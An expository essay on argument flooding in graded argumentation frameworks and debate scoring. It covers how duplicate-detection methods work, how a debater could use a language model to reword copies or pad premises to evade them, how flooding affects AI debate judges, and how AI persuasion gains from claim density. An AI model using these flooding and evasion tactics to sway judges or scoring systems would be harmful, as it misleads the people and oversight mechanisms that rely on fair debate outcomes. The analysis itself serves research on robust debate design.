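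*Dealing with Similarity in Argumentation* (David, 2021) adds that identical attackers should have a combined strength of at most 1. Three identical attackers of strength 1 have a total of 1.5 under both the pairwise average and the function in which attackers weaken each other. Only the ordered functions keep the total within this limit. The differences become much larger in a flood. The next table shows them for exact copies of one weak argument attacking a claim with base score 0.5 under the h-categoriser.

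| Adjustment | Total strength of 100 copies at 0.05 | Claim's strength | Copies needed to match one attacker of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.083 | 16 |
| Pairwise average | 2.50 | 0.143 | 32 |
| Attackers weaken each other | 1.80 | 0.179 | 29 |
| Ordered, strongest first | 0.05 | 0.476 | No number is enough |

The first two adjustments only about double the effort that copying takes. David's limit is also too loose to prevent this kind of flooding, since twenty copies of strength 0.05 could total 1 without exceeding it. A stricter limit would cap the copies' total at the strength of the strongest copy.

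The ordered functions give full protection only when the measured similarity is exactly 1. If the similarity is 0.9, every copy after the first keeps a tenth of its strength. A hundred near-copies of an argument of strength 0.60 then have a total strength of 6.54, almost as much as eleven separate arguments of that strength.

### Which copy keeps its weight?

Amgoud and David let the designer choose the order of the attackers, as long as those of strength zero come last. The choice matters when copies differ in strength. Suppose a claim with base score 0.5 has an attacker of strength 0.8, which lowers it to 0.278, and somebody posts an exact copy of the attacker that raters give only 0.05. The claim stays at 0.278 if the strongest attacker comes first, but if the weakest comes first, the strong attacker loses all its weight and the claim rises to 0.476. The claim's defender could therefore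 cancel most of a good objection's effect by posting a copy that gets a low rating. The principles from 2021 don't rule this out, because their version of monotony covers only additional attackers that are unrelated to the existing ones.

The pairwise average has the same weakness, though the claim rises only to 0.351. Amgoud and colleagues defend averaging for debates in which base scores come from votes, because two wordings of one argument may attract different numbers of votes, and the average may then be fairer than the maximum. If base scores reflect the credibility of sources, they would keep the score from the most credible source. But an opponent can most easily post a bad copy in online debates with votes.

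Keeping only the strongest copy of an argument prevents this sabotage, but a debater who posts a hundred wordings then gets a hundred chances at a mistakenly high rating, as under non-counting rules. Taking the median rating would remove this advantage but let opponents lower the median by posting many bad copies.

### How well can programs recognise duplicates?

All these functions assume that the similarities are already known. Embeddings are a common way to measure them. They represent each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) used embeddings to compare arguments from AI debates on 71 motions in six languages with earlier arguments in the same debate. The scores agreed only weakly with human labels for individual pairs, although the highest-scoring pairs contained more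 real repetition. A high score can also indicate a rebuttal or a refinement, since both return to the earlier point. Chinese debates scored about 0.05 higher than English ones on the same motions, so a single cut-off would flag more arguments in Chinese. Lai recommends using the scores to monitor whole debates, but not to classify individual arguments.

Asking a language model to compare two arguments has produced mixed results.

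- Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, tested models on assigning one of four similarity labels to pairs of arguments. They used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 0.441 without special training. The best model trained on the task, Mistral-22b, scored 0.636.
- Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, had Gemini 3 Flash compare the main arguments of essays. On 100 pairs, it chose the same one of four labels as two human annotators in 69% and 63% of cases. When they reduced the labels to whether or not the arguments substantially overlap, agreement rose to 93% with each annotator.
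- Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked models to count the distinct statements in a set of argument summaries. The resulting redundancy scores had a correlation of up to 0.85 with human judgements, while the annotators' own scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other. Such a count could show that a hundred posts make only a dozen points, but not which posts belong together.

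Even 93% agreement may not be enough for a large debate. Suppose a debate has 100 distinct arguments, which form 4,950 pairs, and the program independently mislabels 7% of those pairs as duplicates. Each argument then has about seven false matches on average, and fewer than one in a thousand has none. If the program merged all arguments connected by a chain of matches, it would probably combine almost the whole debate into a single argument. The actual rate of false matches could be higher or lower, because the 7% includes both missed duplicates and false matches.

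Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, give an example of such a false alarm. GPT-4o mini gave a higher overlap score to two arguments about different subjects, which shared only the general idea of necessity, than to two arguments on the same topic. Their alternative builds on David's work and uses a language model to split each argument into premises and a conclusion. It then calculates

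similarity = σ × premise overlap + (1 − σ) × conclusion overlap

Each overlap is the number of items the two arguments share divided by the total number of distinct items across both. For conclusions, the items are logical consequences, so "the earth is round" partly overlaps with "the earth is round and blue". The designer chooses σ, a number between 0 and 1.

σ should be close to 1 when the goal is to detect repetition among arguments about one claim. All the supporters of a claim may have the same conclusion, so with σ at 0.5, even completely independent supporters would have a similarity of at least 0.5. The ordered function would then reduce the second and third of the three independent witnesses to half strength, and the MLP-based rule would return 0.8 instead of the correct 0.889.

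### A debater who adapts

A debater who knows that a program checks for duplicate arguments can ask a language model to reword them to avoid detection. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that models with up to 175 billion parameters, now several generations old, wrote paraphrases that deceived both people and plagiarism detectors.

Comparing premises makes rewording less effective, but the debater can instead add irrelevant premises to make two arguments look less similar. Suppose the dog argument's premises are that the person may adopt a dog and that the owner forbids pets, and the cat argument differs only in saying "cat" instead of "dog". The two arguments share one of three different premises, so their overlap is 1/3. Adding three irrelevant remarks to the cat argument lowers the overlap to 1/6. For this reason, *A Context-Sensitive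 Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments* (2026) measures similarity only after removing irrelevant information. Heldring and Torres likewise exclude premises that an argument doesn't need. In ordinary text, a program must first recognise which remarks are irrelevant.

The debater can also leave the shared premise unstated. "I may get a dog, so I won't rent this apartment" and "I may get a cat, so I won't rent this apartment" share no stated premise. They overlap only once somebody adds that the owner forbids pets. A language model could easily supply that premise, but the one behind a hundred points about economic policy may be much harder to identify, and different models may supply different ones.

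Better text comparison would still not solve the problem of the witnesses, because similar content is a poor indicator of whether sources depend on each other. If three strangers independently report that a car's brakes failed after a month, their reports may be almost identical. An ordered function would count only one of them and return 0.667, although the correct probability is 0.889. Conversely, three newspapers that describe one witness's account in different words could pass as independent and get 0.889 instead of 0.667.

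### When every argument is different

A flood of arguments that a language model writes without special instructions may be quite repetitive. Kim and colleagues compared essays by people and by five language models on the same questions from *New York Times* debates. About 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments had no substantial match within the group, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When they asked the models for varied answers, the share without a match rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But they measured this in samples of at most five arguments, and a hundred arguments on one question would contain more matches.

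A debater who submits a hundred weak arguments doesn't need them all to be different. Under rules that add up strengths, sixteen weak arguments match a strong one, so perfect duplicate detection would have to remove 85 of the hundred before the rest fell short. If all hundred are unrelated, a function that meets the 2021 requirements must leave every strength unchanged, and the flood keeps its full effect even if careless raters rated the arguments too highly.

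## Can the other side answer a flood?

A hundred unrelated arguments pass any test for duplicates, so the opponent has to deal with them and can try to rebut each one. Under Dung's evaluation, one unanswered reply defeats an argument. Under most graded rules, such a reply only lowers the argument's strength, and the remaining strength still counts.

### What a rebuttal leaves behind

In the choice between two houses, the first house's defender gave two answers to each of three objections. Under the h-categoriser, those three objections together still lower the first house's score as much as a single unanswered objection lowers the second's.

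The cost of answering follows from the formula. Suppose *n* arguments attack a claim, every argument has base score 1, and the claim's defender gives each attacker *k* replies. Each attacker's strength falls to 1/(1 + *k*), so together they contribute *n*/(1 + *k*). To bring this down to 1, the contribution of a single unanswered attacker, *k* must be *n* − 1. The defender therefore needs

*n*(*n* − 1)

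replies, which is 90 for ten attackers and 9,900 for a hundred. A defender who gives each of the ten attackers only one reply still faces the force of five.

The family of rules that Doder and colleagues developed lets a designer adjust how much the number of arguments counts relative to their quality by changing α, but this gives the defender only limited help. Setting α to 2 cuts the number of replies needed against ten attackers from 90 to 48. A hundred attackers still require 8,100 replies, because a higher α also makes large numbers of replies count for less. With α at 0.5, ten attackers require 990 replies.

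DF-QuAD makes the defender's task much easier. A reply of strength *r* reduces its target to 1 − *r* of its base score, so one reply per argument is enough if each reply's strength is close to 1. If ten attackers with base score 1 each receive one reply of strength 0.99, their combined strength is about 0.10. If the replies have strength 0.8, each attacker keeps a strength of 0.2 and their combined strength is 0.89, which is still more than that of one unanswered argument of strength 0.8.

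Floods usually consist of weaker arguments. The next table assumes that the flooder's arguments have base score 0.05 and that every reply has strength 0.8.

| Rule | Strength a weak argument keeps after one reply | Weak arguments needed to match a strong one if each gets one reply | Replies needed to cut 100 weak arguments to the force of one strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | 56% | 29 | 660 |
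| Quadratic energy | 61% | 27 | 291 |
| Euler-based | 49% | 33 | 282 |
| MLP-based | 46% | 35 | 244 |
| DF-QuAD | 20% | 161 | 86 |

If nobody replies, the flooder needs 16 weak arguments under the first four rules and 32 under DF-QuAD. A defender who writes a strong reply to every weak argument therefore only about doubles the number the flooder needs under the first four rules, and multiplies it by five under DF-QuAD.

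The defender is worse off when raters overrate the flood's arguments. The Euler-based rule limits how much attacks can weaken an argument, so ten attackers with a base score of 0.9 each keep a total strength of at least 8.1, whatever the defender writes.

Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, calculated how much a reply restores in a chain where each argument attacks the previous one and all have base score 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the first attack lowers the claim by 0.250 and a reply to it restores 0.125, or half. Under quadratic energy, the attack lowers the claim by 0.100 and the reply restores 0.031. Under the Euler-based rule, the figures are 0.075 and 0.010, so a reply with the same base score as the attack restores only about a seventh of the loss.

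### Cheaper ways to answer

A defender can save effort by finding an assumption that many of the arguments share and attacking them all with a single reply, if the graph allows a reply to have several targets. One reply of strength 0.8 that attacks all hundred weak arguments lowers their DF-QuAD total from 0.994 to 0.634. Under the h-categoriser, the defender needs seven such replies to get the total below 0.8. But somebody has to recognise that the reply applies to each of the hundred arguments. On Kialo, the debate website that Thieyre and colleagues studied, each debate is a tree, so a reply belongs to one claim. Kialo's rules also forbid duplicate claims, so the defender can't copy the reply under the other ninety-nine.

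Under rules that count supporting arguments, the defender can also leave the flood unanswered and strengthen the claim directly. A hundred weak attackers contribute −5 to the total under quadratic energy, the Euler-based rule and the MLP-based rule. Six new supporters of strength 0.8 reduce the net attack to 0.2. A defender who cannot find six good arguments can reduce it to 0.8 with 84 weak ones, while answering the attackers one by one would take hundreds of replies to achieve the same reduction. These rules therefore reward a counter-flood much more than rebuttal, which favors the side that can produce more arguments.

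Flooders can also rebut the other side's good arguments. With one supporter of strength 0.8, a claim that starts at 0.5 falls only to 0.403 under DF-QuAD when a hundred weak arguments attack it directly. If fifty of them attack the supporter instead, its strength drops from 0.8 to 0.06, and the other fifty then bring the claim down to 0.069. DF-QuAD therefore protects a claim with a good supporter only while that supporter stays strong. Under top aggregation with linear influence, the same split attack lowers the supported claim only from 0.9 to 0.855.

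### Turn limits and the last word

Suppose the hundred weak arguments all attack the claim, and its defender has time for only ten replies. Under DF-QuAD, ten replies of strength 0.8 raise the claim's strength from 0.403 to 0.404. The combined strength of the ninety unanswered attackers is still close to the maximum of 1, so weakening the other ten makes almost no difference. The claim doesn't get back above 0.5 until the eighty-sixth reply. With a hundred replies, it reaches 0.583.

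If the flooder speaks last, the defender cannot reply. A defender who speaks last but may post only one argument per turn is in nearly the same position. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, shows that such a limit can decide a debate even without a flood. In his game, two players take turns adding arguments from private stocks. By the end of each of their own turns, the proponent must get the main claim accepted and the opponent must prevent this, and a player who fails loses. The game uses Dung's semantics, which does not assign degrees of strength to arguments.

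In one of Maher's examples, the opponent attacks the claim with two arguments in successive turns, and the proponent rebuts both. The opponent then plays a single argument that defeats both rebuttals. The proponent has another good reply to each original attack but may play only one of them, and so loses a debate they would have won under full disclosure. Allowing several arguments per turn fixes this but also makes flooding possible.

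Maher proved that flooding brings no advantage in this game when turns have no limit. For every move that includes superfluous arguments, there is a smaller move that serves the player at least as well. The player can hold back the other arguments and use them if the opponent's reply makes them necessary. Playing them early reveals them, and one of them may attack an argument the player needs later.

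This depends on being able to use the reserved arguments later. If the debate has a deadline, or the opponent can answer only a few arguments per turn, holding arguments back may mean never using them. Graded scores also matter, because an argument that is superfluous in Maher's sense can still lower the score. Where only a threshold matters, a flooder with plenty of turns could follow Maher's advice and post just enough arguments to cross it each time.

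### Seven agents and twenty arguments

Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues simulated debates in which seven agents try to move a public score towards their own view. For each debate, a program generated a random tree of 20 arguments, with the issue in dispute at the root and attacks as the only links. Each agent knew a random part of the tree. Its opinion was the strength of the issue under the h-categoriser, calculated from the arguments it knew.

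The public debate began with only the issue, at strength 1. In each round, every agent could add one argument that directly attacked the issue or an argument already in the debate. Each agent had a comfort zone, an interval around its opinion. If the public score was outside this zone, the agent chose at random among the arguments that would bring the score closer to its opinion. If the score was inside the zone, the agent could add any argument that kept the score there. The debate ended when no agent added an argument.

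After each round, agents could learn the arguments that others had played. To imitate confirmation bias, the learning rule made an agent more likely to learn an argument that had moved the public score towards its opinion than one that had moved it away. In the tests of learning, the probability was random for the first kind of argument and 0.1 lower for the second, with a minimum of zero. Learning changes an agent's opinion and can create disagreement. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues describe two agents who both put the issue at 0.5 until one learns a rebuttal from the other and moves to 0.67.

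In a second version, agents also voted. After the learning stage, each agent voted for the new arguments it now knew and against those it did not. The votes set each argument's base score:

base score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2.5 × *m*))

Here *m* is the difference between votes for and against, divided by the number of votes. The formula gives strengths from about 0.07, the anti-troll floor, to about 0.92. The highest strength is *e*^2.5, or 12.2, times the lowest, so 13 arguments that everybody rejects outweigh one that everybody accepts if nobody replies to any of them. A designer can change the factor of 2.5, and doubling it would raise the number of rejected arguments needed from 13 to 149.

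Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues tested six hypotheses, with 1,000 debates for each. The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Dissatisfaction is the distance between an agent's opinion and the final public score. The merged score is the issue's strength in a graph that pools all the agents' arguments and weights each one by how many agents know it.

| Hypothesis | Correlation measured | Without votes | With votes |
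|---|---|---|---|
| More learning brings the outcome closer to the merged score | Learning probability and distance from the merged score | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Wider comfort zones leave more agents comfortable | Width of the zone and number of comfortable agents | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Agents who learn more end up more satisfied | Learning probability and average dissatisfaction | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| Larger groups with the same initial knowledge do better | Size of the group and its dissatisfaction | −0.29 | −0.24 |
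| Agents who know more arguments do better | Arguments known at the start and dissatisfaction | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| More learning brings opinions closer together | Learning probability and spread of final opinions | −0.67 | −0.62 |

Voting removed the first effect, but the other five remained. For knowledge, the paper gives identical coefficients and significance levels for both versions, although it describes the correlations with votes as slightly lower, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

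The result about groups is relevant to fake accounts. To test it, the researchers used clones, which are agents with identical starting knowledge. In the version without votes, an argument counts once however many agents play it, so many ignorant clones have no more influence than one and cannot stop a knowledgeable opponent. Extra accounts therefore do little for a debater who has no extra arguments. In the version with votes, clones can vote for each other's arguments, but the correlation was still weak.

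The correlation between agents' knowledge and their satisfaction doesn't necessarily show that more arguments bring more influence. An agent who knows 18 of the 20 arguments starts with an opinion close to the score of the complete tree, and a debate in which most arguments come out will end near that score anyway. Such an agent may be satisfied because its opinion was close to the outcome from the start, even if it did little to change that outcome.

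No agent in these simulations can flood the debate. All arguments come from a finite shared pool, so agents can't invent new ones, and the debate must end by the time they have played every argument they know. In the version without votes, every argument also has a base score of 1, so only rebuttal can make an argument weak. Agents stop adding arguments when the public score suits them, and they agree on which arguments attack which. A simulation of flooding would need at least one agent that can keep generating new weak arguments for as long as the others are willing to answer them.

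### What readers see and when the debate stops

Real debates contain many arguments that nobody answers. Thieyre and colleagues collected 2,959 debates from Kialo, containing 377,182 claims. At least half of the claims had neither an attacker nor a supporter, and at least half had no votes. They gave claims without votes a base score of 0.5, which is a sensible neutral value in their study but would help a flooder. Under DF-QuAD, three unread and unanswered arguments at 0.5 combine to 0.875, which is higher than the score of one strong argument at 0.8.

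The study tests how well somebody who reads only part of a debate can judge the main claim and the arguments directly below it. It compares seven reading orders with the scores from the complete graph. The best order goes through the tree level by level and alternates between arguments for and against, taking the highest-rated first. Readers who follow it recover the correct ranking after 17% to 50% of the arguments, depending on the scoring rule. Reading in chronological order does worse, because people who start a debate tend to support their own side first. When readers were 11% to 12% of the way through, 62% of the arguments added in chronological order were supportive, compared with 54% under the best order.

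Alternating between the two sides would also limit a reader's exposure to a flood. Somebody who reads twenty arguments in this order sees the best ten on each side, even if one side has posted a thousand. But the study treats the score of the complete graph as the correct answer, so if a flood has distorted that score, a reader who avoids the distortion counts as mistaken. Thieyre and colleagues were not studying manipulation, and Kialo's moderators had already removed or merged many unsuitable claims. Another drawback of this order is that readers reach direct arguments before the replies to them. When the researchers gave equal weight to all arguments in the debate, orders that follow each line of argument to its end did best.

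The verdict also depends on when the debate stops. Ganguly and colleagues call a claim safe if its strength reaches the threshold at every stage, and live if it does so at the last stage. A claim oscillates if it crosses the threshold at least once. Every safe claim is live, but a live claim is guaranteed to be safe only in simple cases, such as when the new arguments do not affect existing ones.

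Even a small flood can move a claim back and forth across the threshold, so whoever moves last before the deadline can decide the verdict. For example, under DF-QuAD with a threshold of 0.5, the claim might start at 0.9 with one strong supporter. The thirty-second weak attacker pushes it just below the threshold, and one reply of strength 0.8 lifts it back. The thirty-third attacker pushes it below again. This time one reply raises it only to 0.4999, because the earlier attacker has kept some of its strength, so the defender needs two replies to undo one attack.

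Ganguly and colleagues explain why general guarantees are hard to obtain. In one of their graphs, they raise the strength of a single argument from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. One main claim first gets stronger and then weaker, while another does the opposite. This can happen because an argument can affect a claim through several routes. A debater who strengthens a helpful argument too much can therefore weaken the claim it supports.

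Narrower guarantees are easier to prove. Under the MLP-based rule, a claim that starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength 0.8 stays at or above 0.5 as long as the flooder adds at most sixteen direct attackers of strength 0.05 and does not weaken the supporter. Such a guarantee requires a limit on how many more arguments can be added, and an open debate has no such limit.

### When honest disclosure is the best strategy

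In game theory, mechanism design means choosing rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome. A mechanism is strategy-proof if each participant does best by being honest, whatever the others do. Rahwan and Larson (2008) applied this idea to debates in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*. All debaters submit their arguments at the same time. A rule then accepts every argument that nobody attacks, every argument that these defend, and so on. Each debater wants as many of their own arguments accepted as possible.

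Honesty here means submitting every argument one has. A debater might do better by hiding some. Suppose one debater has arguments 1, 4 and 5, a second has argument 2, and a third has argument 3. Argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks both 4 and 5. If everybody submits everything, the rule accepts arguments 1 and 3, so the first debater gets one argument accepted. If that debater hides argument 1, nothing attacks argument 2, which then defeats 3, and the first debater gets both 4 and 5 accepted.

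The problem is that argument 1 indirectly attacks 4 and 5, which belong to the same debater. Rahwan and Larson proved that the mechanism is strategy-proof if no debater's arguments attack each other, directly or through a chain of an odd number of attacks. They also present this condition as necessary, but they support that claim only with the example, and some graphs are exceptions. If 5 attacked 3 instead of 3 attacking 5, the rule would accept all three of the first debater's arguments, and the debater would gain nothing by hiding argument 1.

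A strategy-proof mechanism can still be easy to flood. In Rahwan and Larson's model, a debater who has a thousand consistent arguments should submit all thousand. The model rules out invented arguments by assuming that an outside verifier checks whether a debater is in a position to make each argument and expels anyone who makes one up. The model has no graded scores, but a similar tension between disclosure and resistance to floods appears when scores are graded. Rules that add up strengths give debaters no reason to hide support and encourage them to produce more, while averaging rewards them for hiding all but their strongest argument.

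Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, studied a more realistic goal, in which each debater cares about one main argument and uses the others only to protect it. They also allowed debaters to invent arguments. Honesty is then the best strategy if two conditions hold for every debater:

- none of the debater's own arguments directly or indirectly attacks the main one;
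- no argument that the debater lacks would directly or indirectly defend the main one.

The second condition assumes that inventing arguments can't help a debater, so debaters have no reason to do it. But a debater with a language model can probably produce some reply to any attack. If the rule accepts that reply as an attack on the attacking argument, the condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. The analysis also treats arguments as either accepted or not, so it doesn't cover the gradual gains from adding weak ones.

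Pan, Larson and Rahwan study a version of Dung's evaluation that finds the largest acceptable sets in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*. A graph can have several of these sets, so the mechanism must choose between them. They show that no strategy-proof mechanism can in general make this choice without bias. This result, too, concerns accepted sets, not graded scores.

### Strength as the value of a game

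Matt and Toni proposed in 2008 to define an argument's strength through an imaginary contest about it. Beuselinck, Delobelle and Vesic, in *On Restricting the Impact of Self-Attacking Arguments in Gradual Semantics*, give the full definition. One player, the proponent, chooses a set of arguments that includes the one in question, and the opponent chooses any set. The proponent's reward is 0 if the proponent's own set contains an attack between its members. It is 1 if there is no such conflict and the opponent's set doesn't attack it. Otherwise the reward is

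½ × (1 + *p*/(*p* + 1) − *o*/(*o* + 1))

where *p* is the number of attacks from the proponent's set on the opponent's, and *o* is the number in the other direction. Both players may choose at random among several sets. The argument's strength is the average reward that the proponent can guarantee against the best possible opponent.

This definition gives graded scores. Suppose a hundred arguments attack a claim and each has one reply that nobody disputes. The proponent chooses the claim and all the replies. Whichever attackers the opponent selects, the proponent attacks each of them once and receives one attack from each, so the reward is ½. A claim with a single attacker and a single reply also gets ½. One reply per attacker is therefore enough to cancel the effect of numbers, whereas under the h-categoriser the total number of replies needed grows with the square of the number of attackers.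 The claim still scores lower than one without attackers, which gets 1.

Unanswered attackers do lower a claim's strength. If the proponent has no reply to *m* of them, the opponent chooses exactly those, and the claim's strength is 1/(2(*m* + 1)). One unanswered attacker leaves it at 0.25 and a hundred leave it at about 0.005. The method has no base scores, so a weak attacker does as much harm as a strong one. It also calculates strength from a complete graph, so it doesn't cover arguments invented later.

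A large flood would stop the calculation before it could distort the result. The players choose among all possible sets of arguments, and the number of sets doubles with each added argument. With 12 arguments, there are about 8 million combinations of the two players' choices, and with 100 there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹. Beuselinck and colleagues report that Matt and Toni themselves found the method could not handle more than about a dozen arguments, even with optimisation.

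Another approach does consider arguments that nobody has made yet. It measures an argument's dialectical strength by the number of ways someone could successfully attack it if the debate continued. A claim that many people have attacked can therefore be stronger than one nobody has attacked, if fewer successful attacks on it are possible. The measure is graded, but it breaks most of the principles that researchers have proposed for graded scores, and it does not start from ratings of each argument's quality. Applying it also requires a list of the possible successful attacks, which does not exist for a claim about economic policy.

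## Are human and AI judges swayed by the number of arguments?

In AI debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge reads what both sides wrote and picks a winner without using a formula. Whether argument flooding works on such a judge depends on how the judge combines arguments. Suppose one group of readers sees a case with a single strong argument, and another group sees the same case with several weak arguments added. If readers add up the strength of the arguments, the longer case will convince more of them. If they average it, the longer case will convince fewer. If they go by the strongest argument alone, both cases will convince the same number.

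Published experiments on this question are hard to interpret because more arguments usually mean more words, and a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that a particular reader finds decisive.

### Three arguments or nine

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published the best-known experiment in 1984. Undergraduates read an editorial that gave either three or nine arguments for a campus policy, all strong or all weak. Some students had much more at stake than others. Catapano summarises the results in *15 reasons you should read this article!*. Among students with little at stake, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, whether they were strong or weak. Among students with a lot at stake, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three.

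The first group's behaviour resembles the simplified card-based rule, which counts arguments regardless of their quality. More surprisingly, the second group was less persuaded by nine equally weak arguments than by three. Adding, averaging and taking the best argument all fail to predict this, because the nine have a larger sum than the three, the same average and an equally strong best argument. The symmetrical sum does predict it, because it treats any argument below 0.5 as evidence against its own side.

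Averaging can predict it too if readers include their initial opinion in the average, as the psychologist Norman Anderson proposed. Let *b* be the initial opinion, *k* its weight measured in arguments, *n* the number of arguments, and *v* the opinion that each argument would produce if it were all the reader had to go on. Then

opinion = (*k* × *b* + *n* × *v*) / (*k* + *n*)

A reader who averages arguments can still respond to their number. If the reader's starting opinion *b* is 0.5 and has a weight *k* of 3, three arguments with a value *v* of 0.8 raise the opinion to 0.65, and nine raise it to 0.725. If *v* is 0.2, three arguments lower the opinion to 0.35, and nine lower it to 0.275. But a flood of weak arguments would do little to persuade this reader. A hundred arguments with *v* at 0.55 raise the opinion only to 0.549, and a hundred with *v* at 0.2 lower it to 0.209. A cumulative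 scoring rule, by contrast, still counts a supporting argument of strength 0.05 as support.

Other experiments disagree on who is swayed by the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Six arguments changed opinions more than two among people who expected to discuss the topic later. Among the rest, likability made a difference but the number of arguments didn't. In a second experiment, less involved readers found one argument from a likable person more persuasive than five from an unlikable one. Perhaps inattentive readers rely on whatever is easiest to notice, such as the length of the list or the author's likability.

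*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) also compares three arguments with nine. To make some students care about the issue, the researchers let them vote on their final examination questions. The arguments were of moderate quality, and their number had no significant main effect. This is roughly what averaging predicts for arguments that barely change a reader's opinion.

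An experiment with mock jurors comes closer to a debate, because the prosecution and the defence each gave one, four or seven arguments. According to Catapano's summary, more arguments from the prosecution made the defendant look guiltier, and more from the defence made the defendant look less guilty.

Petty and Cacioppo tested both strong and weak arguments in sets of three and nine. This separated the number of arguments from their quality, but not from the length of the text, since nine arguments take up more space than three. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite Petty and Cacioppo's result as support for a rule of thumb that long messages are strong ones. A student who only glanced at the editorial could have followed this rule without counting the arguments.

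In an experiment that varied the number of people and the number of distinct arguments in a set of posts, the number of posts had the largest effect on readers' beliefs, while the diversity of the arguments had little effect. Rewording one argument may therefore work as well on people as on a scoring rule that doesn't detect duplicates.

### When weak arguments hurt their own side

Several lines of research have found that adding weak material to a strong case weakens it. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which people make less extreme predictions when they receive irrelevant details along with informative ones, even though the irrelevant details should make no difference.

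Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found that adding something slightly positive to a package can lower its perceived value, an effect they called the presenter's paradox. Buyers offered about $242 for an iPod with a cover, but $177 for the same package with a free music download added. When other participants chose which package to offer, 92% picked the one with the download. People seem to add up the items' values when they put a package together, but average them when they judge one. A debater may make the same mistake and weaken a case by padding it.

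Anderson's formula reproduces this. With the same initial opinion and weight as before, one argument with *v* at 0.8 raises the reader's opinion to 0.575. Three more arguments with *v* at 0.55 would each raise the initial opinion slightly if presented alone, but adding them to the first argument lowers the opinion to 0.564.

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported in 2011 on the weak evidence effect, in which weak evidence for an outcome can make people think it less likely than if they had heard no evidence at all. For example, people who learn of a small tax credit for electric cars may become more doubtful that such cars will be common in fifteen years. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the weak cause and forget other causes that might bring about the same result.

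Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) proposed a different explanation, which matters more for debates. If an advocate can choose what to present and offers only weak evidence, a sensible listener infers that there was nothing better. The researchers tested this with a game in which a contestant reveals one of several hidden sticks to show that the sticks are long. Revealing a stick that was only slightly long backfired, but only with participants who expected contestants to show their best stick first. By the same reasoning, a judge who sees a hundred weak arguments and no strong one has reason to think the debater has no strong one.

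Whether padding hurts also depends on what the judge can compare. In a study by Christopher Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one slightly more. A debate judge sees both sides, but does not see the same side with and without its padding, so dilution is still possible.

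### Looking like an expert, looking biased

Catapano ran three experiments with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala to find out why the number of arguments sometimes has so little effect. In the first, 369 people saw a social media post that recommended a brand of coffee and gave either three or nine reasons. Giving nine reasons made the post more persuasive by making its author seem more knowledgeable, but less persuasive by making the author seem more biased. Overall, ratings of the coffee rose slightly, but people were no more interested in trying it.

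The researchers picked the reasons at random from a list of ten, so the reasons were equally good on average in short and long posts. But the best reason on the list had a 30% chance of appearing in a post with three reasons and a 90% chance in a post with nine. Readers who judged a post only by its best reason would therefore also have preferred the longer post, so even the slight increase isn't clear evidence that readers add up the strength of the reasons.

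In the second experiment, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer, and their opinions of the restaurant did not differ. In the third, 969 people read between one and ten reviews, and ten again left opinions no more favorable than one. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and on average they became suspicious at 3.32 reviews. The reviewer seemed both more expert and more biased as soon as there was a second review.

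These results may not carry over to debates. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, a paper on the same two effects, reports that using many arguments can clearly help or clearly hurt, depending on whether the audience cares more about expertise or about the absence of an intent to persuade. Everyone knows that debaters are trying to persuade, so a long list reveals little new about their motive, and the appearance of expertise may matter more. In advertising, Pozharliev (2025) argues in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness* that the effect of the number of arguments depends on the type of product.

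A flooder can also post from many accounts, so that readers have no reason to suspect one eager author. This could backfire if the arguments are weak. Harkins and Petty reported in 1981 that people think longer about a claim when several sources support it, which makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

Much less is known about how people respond to the number of attacks. Many scoring rules assume that an argument with fewer attackers is stronger. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, tested this assumption against human judgements, using arguments that one person attacks and another then defends. People rated such an argument lower than when it stood alone, even though the defence had answered the attack. The researchers concluded that this supports at most the narrower principle that having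 no attacker is better than having one. The results don't show how people would compare one attacker with a hundred.

### Persuasion by the mass of facts

The largest body of data on AI persuasion suggests that models are more persuasive when they make more claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 19 language models could shift opinions on 707 political issues. It reported three experiments with 76,977 participants and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

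The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting strategies made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size mattered much less. The most persuasive systems filled their answers with claims that a reader could in principle check, and this density of information accounted for roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasion between models.

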